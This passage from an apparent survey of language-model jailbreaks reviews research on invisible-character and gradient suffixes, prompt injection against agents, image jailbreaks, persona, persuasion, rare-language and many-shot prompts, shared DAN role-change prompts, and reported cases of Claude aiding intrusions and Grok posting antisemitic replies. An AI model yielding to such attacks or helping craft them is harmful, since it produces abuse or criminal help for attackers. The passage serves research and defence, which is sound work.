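Changes to text are normally visible, but *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make invisible ones. Some formatting characters have no visible effect after an ordinary letter. A message with hundreds of them at the end looks the same as it would without them, but the model receives them as extra tokens.

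Their program changed some of the invisible characters at random and kept a change if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeing word. When a suffix worked for one request, the program used it as the starting point for requests that didn't yet have a working suffix. The team tested 50 AdvBench instructions on four open models and counted a reply as a success only if a GPT-4 model scored it ten out of ten.

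| Model | Request alone | Random invisible characters | Optimised invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

The middle column matters because any odd characters might confuse a model, even ones not chosen by the search. Such characters had some effect on Vicuna and Mistral, but most of the success came from the search. The program could sample several replies to each prompt, so a user with a single try should expect a lower success rate. Gao and colleagues tested no commercial products, and a service that strips invisible characters from messages would presumably stop this attack.

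This attack comes closer to the narrow definition than any other text attack described here. The ordinary input is the plain request, which the model nearly always refuses. The altered request looks identical on a screen, so the correct response must be the same for both. But the change is large, even though it is invisible. Most of these characters become three or four tokens each, so a one-sentence request grows by thousands of tokens. The definition doesn't have to specify whether a change must be small or hard to see when it is applied to photographs, because a numerically small change to a photograph is normally also hard to see, but the distinction matters for text.

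Gao and colleagues also used the method for prompt injection. A user asks the model whether a film review is positive or negative, but the text includes an instruction to check a message for spam instead. With optimised invisible characters, all four models did the spam check in all 50 trials. The method's success at both attacks is weak evidence that jailbreaks and injections exploit the same weakness, because the search raises the probability of whatever text the attacker chooses. Its objective doesn't refer to refusals or to who wrote the instructions, so the same search could presumably also make a model answer in rhyme.

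### Newer models

The rates from 2023 are out of date because GPT-4 and Claude 2 are several generations old and their successors have had much more safety training. Research on suffixes has continued, and *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists later methods that change the target, the starting point or the position of the added tokens. Success on the small open models that researchers use for the search is still weak evidence of success on large commercial ones.

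*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) is the clearest recent test of whether text attacks transfer between models. The team adapted Zou and colleagues' search to attack agents that handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and office chat in a simulation. They put the attacker's text in material that the agent read during its work, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's task, such as sending a particular email. They developed the attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then selected successful cases and tried them on seven other models.

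Between 22% and 36% of attempts succeeded on three larger Qwen models, compared with fewer than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because the agent had to carry out an exact action and the attack often had no refusal to overcome. They still suggest that text optimised on one family of models no longer carries over to others as easily as it did from Vicuna to GPT-3.5.

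Hofer and colleagues also ran the search with random candidates instead of ones chosen using the gradient. On two of the four kinds of task, random search succeeded in about 33% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for the gradient version. The gradient may therefore matter less for text than the 2023 work implied, which fits with the difficulty of jumping between words. If so, an attacker needs a way to measure progress but may not need access to the model's internals.

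Results with images have been more mixed. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a large study that mostly failed to make universal image jailbreaks work on models other than those used to create them. The jailbreaks transferred partially between models that had started out identical and differed only in some of their later training. Qi and colleagues had found some transfer, but the strongest was between two models built on Vicuna. One explanation in the 2024 study is that an image has so many pixels to adjust that the search can easily find a pattern that exploits one model's quirks but doesn't work on others.

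In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by restricting the search. Their program kept moving, rotating and resizing the picture during the search, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. These restrictions lowered the picture's success rate from 90% to 82% of requests on the model it was made for, but raised the average on other models from 52% to 72%. The restricted search also produced shapes that looked a bit like letters, which many models learn to read.

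Three small commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, complied with an average of 32.3% of requests when given the new picture, compared with 20.0% with no attack. With Qi and colleagues' method, they complied with only 11.5%. Cui and colleagues attribute this low rate to poor transfer, but that can't be the whole reason, because in their tests Qi and colleagues' method also did worse than no attack on the model used to make the image.

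The highest recent success rates come from experiments that Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran in September and October 2026 and reported in *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026). Their program finds two altered versions of an ordinary picture that jailbreak the model, then looks for a curved path of intermediate pictures between them, keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of the original. On the open model they used for this, all 21 pictures sampled along the path worked, compared with 12 of 21 when the team blended the two end pictures. Successful pictures therefore seem to form connected regions rather than being isolated. To attack another model, the team trained small programs to predict whether it would answer and whether the answer would be harmful, which requires first collecting examples of that model's behaviour.

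The resulting pictures succeeded for 41.9% of requests on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages need care because the 13 categories include financial advice and legal opinions, which a model may have good reason to give. The success rates were 59.8% and 65.6% for financial advice, 27.1% and 31.7% for hate speech, and 20.6% and 29.9% for illegal activity. Zhang and colleagues give no rate for either model with the plain requests, so it isn't clear how much of this success is due to the altered pictures. They compare their method with an older one that writes the request inside the image, which averaged 17.3% and 19.7%. Small changes to images therefore remain a problem for commercial models from 2026, though how large a problem is uncertain.

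### Which of these jailbreaks are adversarial examples?

The slightly altered panda meets even the narrow definition, if complying with a prohibited request counts as an error. A limited change to the pixels made MiniGPT-4 much more likely to comply, although the request and the correct response stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues' pictures are of the same type. At least some jailbreaks are therefore adversarial examples, because researchers made them with the same objective and limit on δ that they would use against a classifier.

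Zou and colleagues' suffixes and Cui and colleagues' picture meet only the wide definition. The program built the picture from random pixels and didn't have to keep it close to any photograph. Gao and colleagues' invisible characters meet the narrow definition if we measure distance by what a human reader sees, but not if we measure it by counting tokens.

These experiments don't settle how to classify the jailbreaks that people write themselves. Carlini and colleagues distinguish their optimised inputs, which they didn't try to make meaningful, from what they call social engineering, such as asking a model to play a racist character. An odd string of tokens and the kitchen play can both make a model output a recipe without working in the same way.

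But the line between the two isn't sharp. Some of Zou and colleagues' suffixes contained readable fragments that read roughly as requests for the agreeing opening, even though the search had started from an arbitrary string. Where the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, a team member spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request by hand, and nearly all of the requests then worked. Hofer and colleagues also tested a search called TAP, in which one language model writes attacks, another scores them and the program develops the most promising. TAP produced fluent English, such as fake notices from an administrator, and succeeded in about 45% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for the gradient-based search. On GPT-5 it succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts, but for 30% of the tasks at least one of four separate searches found an attack that worked.

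A program can write the sort of message that a person would, so how an attack was found is a poor guide to what kind of attack it is. This makes no difference under the wide definition, which covers inputs designed to cause an error, whether by a person or a program.

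## Experiments with jailbreaks written in ordinary language

Most people who jailbreak a chat model write a story, make an argument or translate the request into another language, rather than use a search program. Experiments with such prompts have produced the best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work. They have also shown that many published success rates are too high, because a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless.

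### Two proposed causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in refusal training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse prohibited requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a user asks the pancake model for a recipe and tells it to begin with a cheerful phrase of agreement. An instruction about style is normally harmless, so training favours following it. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation, so it carries on with the recipe. Zou and colleagues' suffixes rely on the same tendency, but here the user asks for the opening in plain words.

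Mismatched generalisation arises because a model's pre-training covers a much wider range of text than its refusal training, so the model may understand kinds of input that its refusal training never covered. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard code for writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model can learn to read Base64 during pre-training, but its developer has probably never trained it to refuse harmful requests written in Base64.

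To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They read every reply and counted an attack as successful if the reply addressed the original request, whether or not its content was accurate. The table gives the success rates for some of the methods.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
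|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeing opening required | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting required instead | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Best combination of methods | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

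On GPT-4, the agreeing opening worked for seven of the 32 requests and its control, a neutral greeting, worked for two, a difference that could be chance. The rules against refusal wording worked for eight requests and their control, the reversed rules, worked for none, a difference less likely to be chance. The two sets of rules were about equally long and odd, so their content must have mattered.

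Combined attacks that exploited both causes succeeded far more often than their separate parts. The best combination also worked on requests that Wei and colleagues had not seen while designing the attacks, succeeding on 93% of 317 such requests with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude.

Claude v1.3 refused almost every request framed as role-play, even a harmless question, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. Other jailbreaks still worked, so training against one kind had not protected it against the rest.

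GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer than GPT-4 against Base64 requests. It complied with only 3% of them, because it usually couldn't read them. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem. Each new ability gives developers another kind of input to cover, and competing objectives come from the aims of training, which don't change with size.

### How the explanation has held up

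Researchers still sort jailbreaks by these two causes, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does. Its continued use makes the scheme convenient but isn't evidence that it is right.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with prompts that break off partway, so that the natural continuation is the prohibited text. The researchers trained a model to refuse three forms of unfinished prompt. The training didn't carry over to most other forms, and the model became more vulnerable to many of them, as one would expect if refusal training generalises poorly. The training also helped more with complete prompts than with unfinished ones. The researchers' explanation is that an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's pre-trained tendency to continue a text coherently, which is a case of competing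 objectives.

The explanation has two weaknesses. Wei and colleagues could not see inside GPT-4 or Claude or examine their training data, so they inferred the causes from behaviour alone. Mismatched generalisation is also hard to refute, because every successful jailbreak is in some sense an input that refusal training failed to generalise to. The idea is more useful when researchers use it to make predictions, such as that a model will become vulnerable to jailbreaks written in a code once it learns to read that code.

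### The main families

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of ordinary-language jailbreak on the same 50 AdvBench requests. They tested three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) and scored the replies with three judges. The first judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third was a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The table averages the results over the three models.

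| Method | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Twenty examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The number of attempts at each request varied by method: five for persuasion, four for translation, and one each for fiction and the examples.

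**Personas and fiction.** The user asks the model to play a character or write a story in which the prohibited content appears, as in the kitchen play. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version in which characters in a science-fiction story create further stories inside it. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of persona prompts to competing objectives, since the model has detailed instructions for staying in character and refusing would break those instructions. Fiction raised the success rate from 8.0% to 37.3% when measured with the judge that checked for specific and convincing answers. The trained classifier detected no successes, perhaps because it handles narrative badly.

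In a **persuasion** jailbreak, the user gives the model reasons to comply, for example by claiming to be a chef with forty guests waiting for pancakes. This is also a case of competing objectives, because the reasons appeal to the model's training to be helpful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which seven principles from the psychology of persuasion raised average compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. The most effective principle was commitment, in which the user first gets the model to agree to a small request.

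Some techniques that work on people work poorly on language models. In the "door in the face" technique, the requester asks for something large, is turned down, and then asks for something smaller. In the original experiment, this raised people's compliance from 16.7% to 50%, but similar approaches have been among the weakest strategies against language models.

Recent commercial models resist persuasion much better than small open ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges found the reply harmful. A single persuasive message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8. On Fable 5.1 the rate was 7.63%, so a higher version number doesn't guarantee more resistance.

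**Unusual languages and codes.** These jailbreaks are the standard example of mismatched generalisation. Nguyen and colleagues translated the requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the replies back into English. Only 4% of cases produced nothing but refusals, but only 2.7% produced a specific and convincing answer. Of the 50 Vicuna replies the team examined, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

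This result doesn't refute mismatched generalisation, which requires a model that understands the input. These small models may understand too little Guarani either to refuse or to help. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) similarly found that models seldom refused many attacks that use codes and rare languages, but gave poor answers. It warns that such attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at those languages and codes.

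**Many examples of compliance.** The user fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers prohibited questions, then adds a real one. A model trained to continue text tends to continue the pattern, so pre-training competes with refusal. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also describes this kind of prompt, in which each example makes the badly behaved component more probable. With twenty examples, Nguyen and colleagues raised the rate on Vicuna from 24% to 44%, but it stayed at 0% on Llama 2 and reached only 2% on Qwen3.

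**Gradual requests.** The user starts with harmless questions and approaches the prohibited one over several turns. With the pancake model, the conversation might move from the history of breakfast to the chemistry of batter and then to quantities. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that many safeguards work best when a single message states the harmful aim openly. The experiments in *MultiBreak* (2026) confirm that messages that look harmless individually can together jailbreak a model.

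*SoK* tested whether the length of a conversation alone weakens a model's refusals. It compared three approaches on four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3: asking a prohibited question directly, asking it after a long conversation that did not build up to it, and escalating to it step by step over an equally long conversation. Escalation worked best on all four models, and the other two approaches did about equally well. The order and content of the questions therefore seem to matter more than their number. Gradual requests may exploit both causes, since earlier agreement makes a sudden refusal less natural and refusal training may include few long conversations.

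A user may not need any of these methods with a weak model. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, unchanged. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and for half the requests, the judge that looked for specific and convincing answers accepted at least one reply. Some of the replies were incoherent, and the judge also had a hundred chances per request to make a mistake. But a jailbreak's success rate over many attempts means little without the plain request's rate over the same number of attempts.

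### Racist abuse

Racist abuse is harmful in itself. A reply can be factually wrong, badly written or spoken by a fictional character and still be abusive, so a judge doesn't have to check whether the reply would help anyone do anything.

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) measured how personas affect abusive output. They assigned 90 personas to GPT-3.5, from historical figures to simple descriptions such as "a bad person", and collected more than half a million replies. In the main test, they asked the model to say something bad about various groups, countries, professions and other subjects. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 using Perspective, an automatic service that rates text for toxicity, and took the highest score from five replies to each prompt. They also measured how often the model answered requests for something toxic.

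| Persona | Toxicity | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% |

The "good person" is a useful control because it shows that a persona doesn't by itself cause abuse. GPT-3.5 was also more toxic when imitating historical figures that an earlier OpenAI model rated as more likely to be "bad".

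Toxicity also depended on which group the replies were about. Averaged over personas, it ranged from 0.10 for African people to 0.29 for Northern Europeans. Deshpande and colleagues note that this reverses the usual pattern of online abuse and suggest that the human feedback used in safety training may have covered some groups better than others. If so, the differences are a small example of mismatched generalisation, because the model learned not to insult the groups its training emphasised but only partly extended this to others.

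Deshpande and colleagues set the persona in the system prompt, which an ordinary user can't normally change, so their results apply most directly to people building applications. The persona was still a jailbreak of the model because it got around OpenAI's refusal training, but Wei and colleagues would not have allowed their attacker to set the system prompt.

The 2023 rates no longer hold for OpenAI's models. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study that asked models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups. They sent each model 1,836 prompts, a third of them plain and the rest wrapped in one of two known jailbreaks. GPT-4 produced 312 hateful replies in the original study, but the version Becker and colleagues tested produced none. GPT-5 nano and the openly available gpt-oss-20b also produced none, while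 Mistral 7B, a small open model, produced 1,253.

Across all nine models, 13% of plain prompts and 39% of jailbroken ones led to hate speech. Not every prompt asked for something negative, which lowered both shares. GPT-5 mini labelled the replies and agreed with a human annotator on 87.6% of a sample, which is good enough to trust the large differences. Both jailbreaks were already public, and a developer can train a model against known prompts. The zeros for OpenAI's newer models therefore show that they resist these two jailbreaks, but are little evidence that they would resist new ones.

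Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, used a much wider range of personas. They derived some from hateful posts on the message board 4chan and took others from a general collection, then asked eight models to write each character's private views about a group as part of a novel. A reply counted as hate speech if at least four of six automatic judges classified it that way. The hateful personas led to hate speech in 21.3% of replies and the general ones in 6.8%. The paper attributes both rates to GPT-4o mini, but elsewhere gives that model an overall rate of 3.6%, so the two rates probably cover all eight models.

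The experiment also shows that agreeing to play a hateful character isn't the same as producing abuse. GPT-4o mini replied to 70.5% of the prompts, but only 3.6% of those replies were hateful. Part of the gap arises because half the prompts asked for the character's positive views, and the model probably also wrote mild versions of the negative ones. Llama 3.1 8B replied to 99.2% of the prompts, and 18.7% of its replies were hateful. Claude 3 Haiku replied to only 12.3%. A judge that counted every reply as abuse would have greatly overestimated how much abuse all three models produced.

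### Help with crimes

An attacker who asks for help with a crime gains little from a vague or wrong answer. Suppose a tester sends 100 such requests. The model refuses 40 and answers 60, but only 25 of the answers are usable. The measured success rate is 60% if the judge counts every reply that isn't a refusal, but 25% if it counts only usable answers.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed the StrongREJECT benchmark to measure whether jailbroken models give usable answers. Its requests cover six kinds of content that the main developers all prohibit, including violence, illegal goods and disinformation. Each request has a checkable answer that someone with internet access could write within an hour. Older collections were built less carefully. Of AdvBench's 520 requests, 24 are for bomb-making instructions, and a request in another collection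 asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any.

A language model reads each request and reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and convincing it is from 1 to 5. StrongREJECT converts the two ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore always scores 0, and so does a compliant reply that is completely vague and unconvincing. A reply rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing gets (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. If the 25 usable answers in the example average 0.8 and the other 35 unrefused replies average 0.1, the mean over all 100 requests is 0.235.

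Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to check the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores from a judge that searched for refusal phrases averaged 0.48 above the human ratings, while StrongREJECT's averaged 0.01 above. But StrongREJECT rates how convincing an answer sounds, so it may miss a plausible error that an expert would catch.

The new scores made many known jailbreaks look weak. An earlier study had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, and had printed the beginning of what seemed to be bomb instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full replies were mostly empty or incoherent. They also tested 37 methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, and most scored poorly. These low scores don't show that the models were safe, because an attacker who could pick the best method for each request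 would have averaged at least 0.95 on every model.

Part of the explanation is that a jailbreak can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues applied the same 37 methods to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Dolphin had no refusals to overcome, so the methods could change its answers only by affecting their quality. The methods that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

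Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions that have known answers. Their approach was like the pancake example: they took harmless subjects, such as school mathematics, and trained or instructed models to refuse them. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

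tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / original accuracy

Only questions that the jailbroken model answers count towards its accuracy. In the example of 100 requests, the model answers 60 and 25 of those answers are usable, so its accuracy is about 42%. If the model could give usable answers to 80% of the requests before its developer trained it to refuse, the tax is (80 − 42) / 80, or about 48%.

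The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school problems. After an attack called PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, it lost up to 91% of that accuracy. Prompts with many examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little but often failed to get an answer. In one test, they succeeded for fewer than 20% of biology questions. So a method's success at preventing refusals was a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

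Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a product. They reworded school problems to be about bombs, drugs and similar subjects, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse 92.8% of them. To control for the effect of the strange wording, they wrote matching questions about unicorns and magic potions. Two attacks got answers to more than 99% of the bomb and drug versions, but accuracy was as much as 26% lower than on the unicorn versions.

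It is less clear whether better models lose a smaller share of their accuracy when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found no such difference between versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues found a large difference between models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a paper from Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, to multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

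The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. In the earlier study, the attacks that worsened answers the most had another model rewrite the prompt. Zhu and colleagues instead put each question into a fixed text or code. They also tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used codes, and these account for much of the difference between models. Every model above Haiku lost less than a tenth of its accuracy under role-play and other methods without codes. Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, so a code that produces nonsense from a weaker model can produce a good answer from a better one, if the better model doesn't refuse. This supports Wei and colleagues' expectation that new abilities would create new ways to attack models, and the warning in *Jailbreak-Tuning*.

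The loss was still larger on harder tasks. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 on a longer task, the average loss was 40%. A jailbreak may therefore be more useful for getting a fact than help with a complicated plan, but the gap could narrow as models improve.

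### The wide definition again

Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from adversarial examples. They say that jailbreaks aim to bring out unsafe abilities rather than cause errors, that one method can work for many requests, and that people can usually read the prompts. The first reason is also Shayegani and colleagues' objection, and it doesn't hold if complying is the wrong decision. The other two don't exclude jailbreaks from the wide definition, which covers readable inputs as well as gibberish. Zou and colleagues' suffixes also worked for many requests.

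Ordinary-language jailbreaks clearly do not meet the narrow definition. Adding a story within a story or two hundred invented exchanges to a one-line request is a large and obvious change. Translating the request or encoding it in Base64 comes closer, because it preserves the request's meaning and therefore the correct response. Replacing words in a film review with synonyms is supposed to do the same. But translation and Base64 change nearly every character, so the result is obviously different from the original.

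Mismatched generalisation resembles the failure of an image classifier more closely than competing objectives do, since classifiers often make mistakes on inputs unlike those in their training. Competing objectives have no obvious equivalent in a classifier, which normally has only one task, but the wide definition covers both causes.

When a jailbreak builds up gradually over several requests, it is harder to say which input is the adversarial example. The model should answer a question about the history of breakfast, and perhaps the next few questions too, so only the conversation as a whole can count as the input that causes the error.

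Llama 2's answers to repeated plain requests don't fit either definition well. The attacker changed nothing, so the perturbation, written δ in work on images, was zero. The narrow definition starts from an input that the model handles correctly, but a model that refuses a request 99 times and answers it once handles it correctly only most of the time.

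## Jailbreaks observed in deployed systems

### Prompts that users share

Users began sharing jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets, and 1,405 of them (about 9%) were jailbreaks.

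The researchers relied mainly on users' own labels, such as a "Jailbreak" tag on a post, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. As a check, three people independently sorted 200 of each, and their answers agreed almost perfectly.

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most active posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, soon extending them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

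Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 groups, most of them tiny. The prompts in the earliest and most widespread of the larger groups instruct ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character who doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. The first DAN prompt in the collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. DAN prompts stopped spreading after October, perhaps because OpenAI kept patching its models.

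Later groups combined more techniques and used more words. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens, one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt. Lengths peaked in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards.

Reddit and Discord supplied most of the collected jailbreaks until August 2023, but websites supplied more than 75% from September. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to repost a prompt publicly, and one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. A collection like this one therefore misses prompts that people kept private.

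It is harder to tell what people wanted from the models, because a DAN prompt can be used with any request, and Shen and colleagues collected only the prompts, not the conversations that followed. A few groups of prompts have an obvious aim, such as getting the model to swear in every sentence. Most of the jailbreaks resembled ordinary prompts for role-playing games, so a filter based on subject matter would have trouble detecting them.

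Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest groups, using 390 questions they supplied themselves. The questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted at the time, from hate speech to legal advice. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the time with no jailbreak, 68.5% with the average jailbreak and 99.8% with the best one. The 41% figure is high partly because GPT-3.5 often answered questions about politics, law and money without a jailbreak. On such subjects, a jailbreak could even cause a refusal. With one persona, GPT-3.5 declined to write campaign emails that it normally wrote in full, on the grounds that its character existed for another purpose.

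Individual prompts soon became less effective. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks worked in fewer than one attempt in ten. But when Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. OpenAI seems to have blocked particular wordings more thoroughly than the ideas behind them.

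Shen and colleagues counted each prompt once, no matter how often people used it, so the 9% is not the share of ChatGPT conversations in which someone attempted a jailbreak. Nobody outside OpenAI could calculate that share.

### Public competitions

Competition organisers can record every attempt, including the failures. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts.

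In each of ten challenges, the organisers gave a model a task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and inserted the participant's text into the instructions. The participant had to make the model print a fixed, harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers could therefore judge attempts automatically without eliciting dangerous output. Participants could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or FlanT5-XXL. They earned more points for shorter prompts, and double points for attacks on ChatGPT.

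Participants solved nine of the ten challenges within days, although the organisers had believed their instructions were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

Participants tried 560,161 prompts on a practice page, and 7.7% of them worked. They formally submitted another 41,596, and 83% of those worked. The challenges were the same, but people submitted what had already succeeded on the practice page. Most public evidence about jailbreaks is more like the submitted prompts, because people tend to post only what worked.

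HackAPrompt tested prompt injection more than jailbreaking, since participants had to override a builder's instruction rather than a refusal. Schulhoff and colleagues argue that someone who can force a model to print an arbitrary phrase may also be able to force it to print abusive text. That is plausible, but they would also have to overcome the model's refusal training.

A larger competition in 2025 tested AI agents, which are closer to how AI is now used. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants sent 1.8 million attacks to agents built on 22 leading models. More than 60,000 of these, about 3%, made an agent break its rules, for example by disclosing private data or carrying out a prohibited financial transaction. The success rate was lower than in HackAPrompt, but the tasks were different, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how much models had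 improved.

### Misuse that developers report

Developers can see conversations that outside researchers can't, and some publish reports on users they catch misusing their models. In November 2025, Anthropic described in detail a case it had detected that September. A group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into the computers of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

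The attackers jailbroke Claude by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers needed the jailbreak because Claude would have refused the operation if they had described it honestly, but they still had to choose the targets, build the software that directed Claude and approve the main steps. Claude also made their work harder at times by reporting login details that didn't work.

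A report on the first months of 2026 from the security organisation OWASP includes another break-in. According to Claw Times, attackers used Claude and related tools from late December 2025 to survey the systems of Mexican government agencies and develop ways into them. Their use of Claude doesn't by itself mean that they jailbroke it. Much of the work of a break-in, such as listing the programs on a network, is also routine for network defenders, so a model may help with it without any deception.

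Developers' reports are a poor basis for estimating how common such misuse is. A developer can report only what it detects, chooses which cases to publish, and has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. If someone downloads an open-weight model and jailbreaks it on their own computer, the developer will probably never know.

### Racist output from Grok

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some users were deliberately provoking it. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate.

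xAI's apology on 12 July gave more weight to the company's own mistake. An update to the software around the model had brought back old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. They told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When the post was extremist, Grok tended to follow its lead. xAI said that the underlying language model was not the cause.

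Grok was abusive when users provoked it because xAI had instructed it to echo their provocations. Deshpande and colleagues had produced a similar effect in 2023 by putting a hateful persona in the system prompt. Counting all of Grok's abuse as the result of jailbreaks would be misleading, because xAI had already weakened the refusals that a jailbreak normally has to overcome. Screenshots of abusive replies seldom show this, since they don't include the system prompt.

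### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict, for the first time, a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

Anthropic's Mythos models are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June the company released a new one, Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5, the same model with much stricter safeguards, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), these safeguards included filters called classifiers, which the company had deliberately set to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin.

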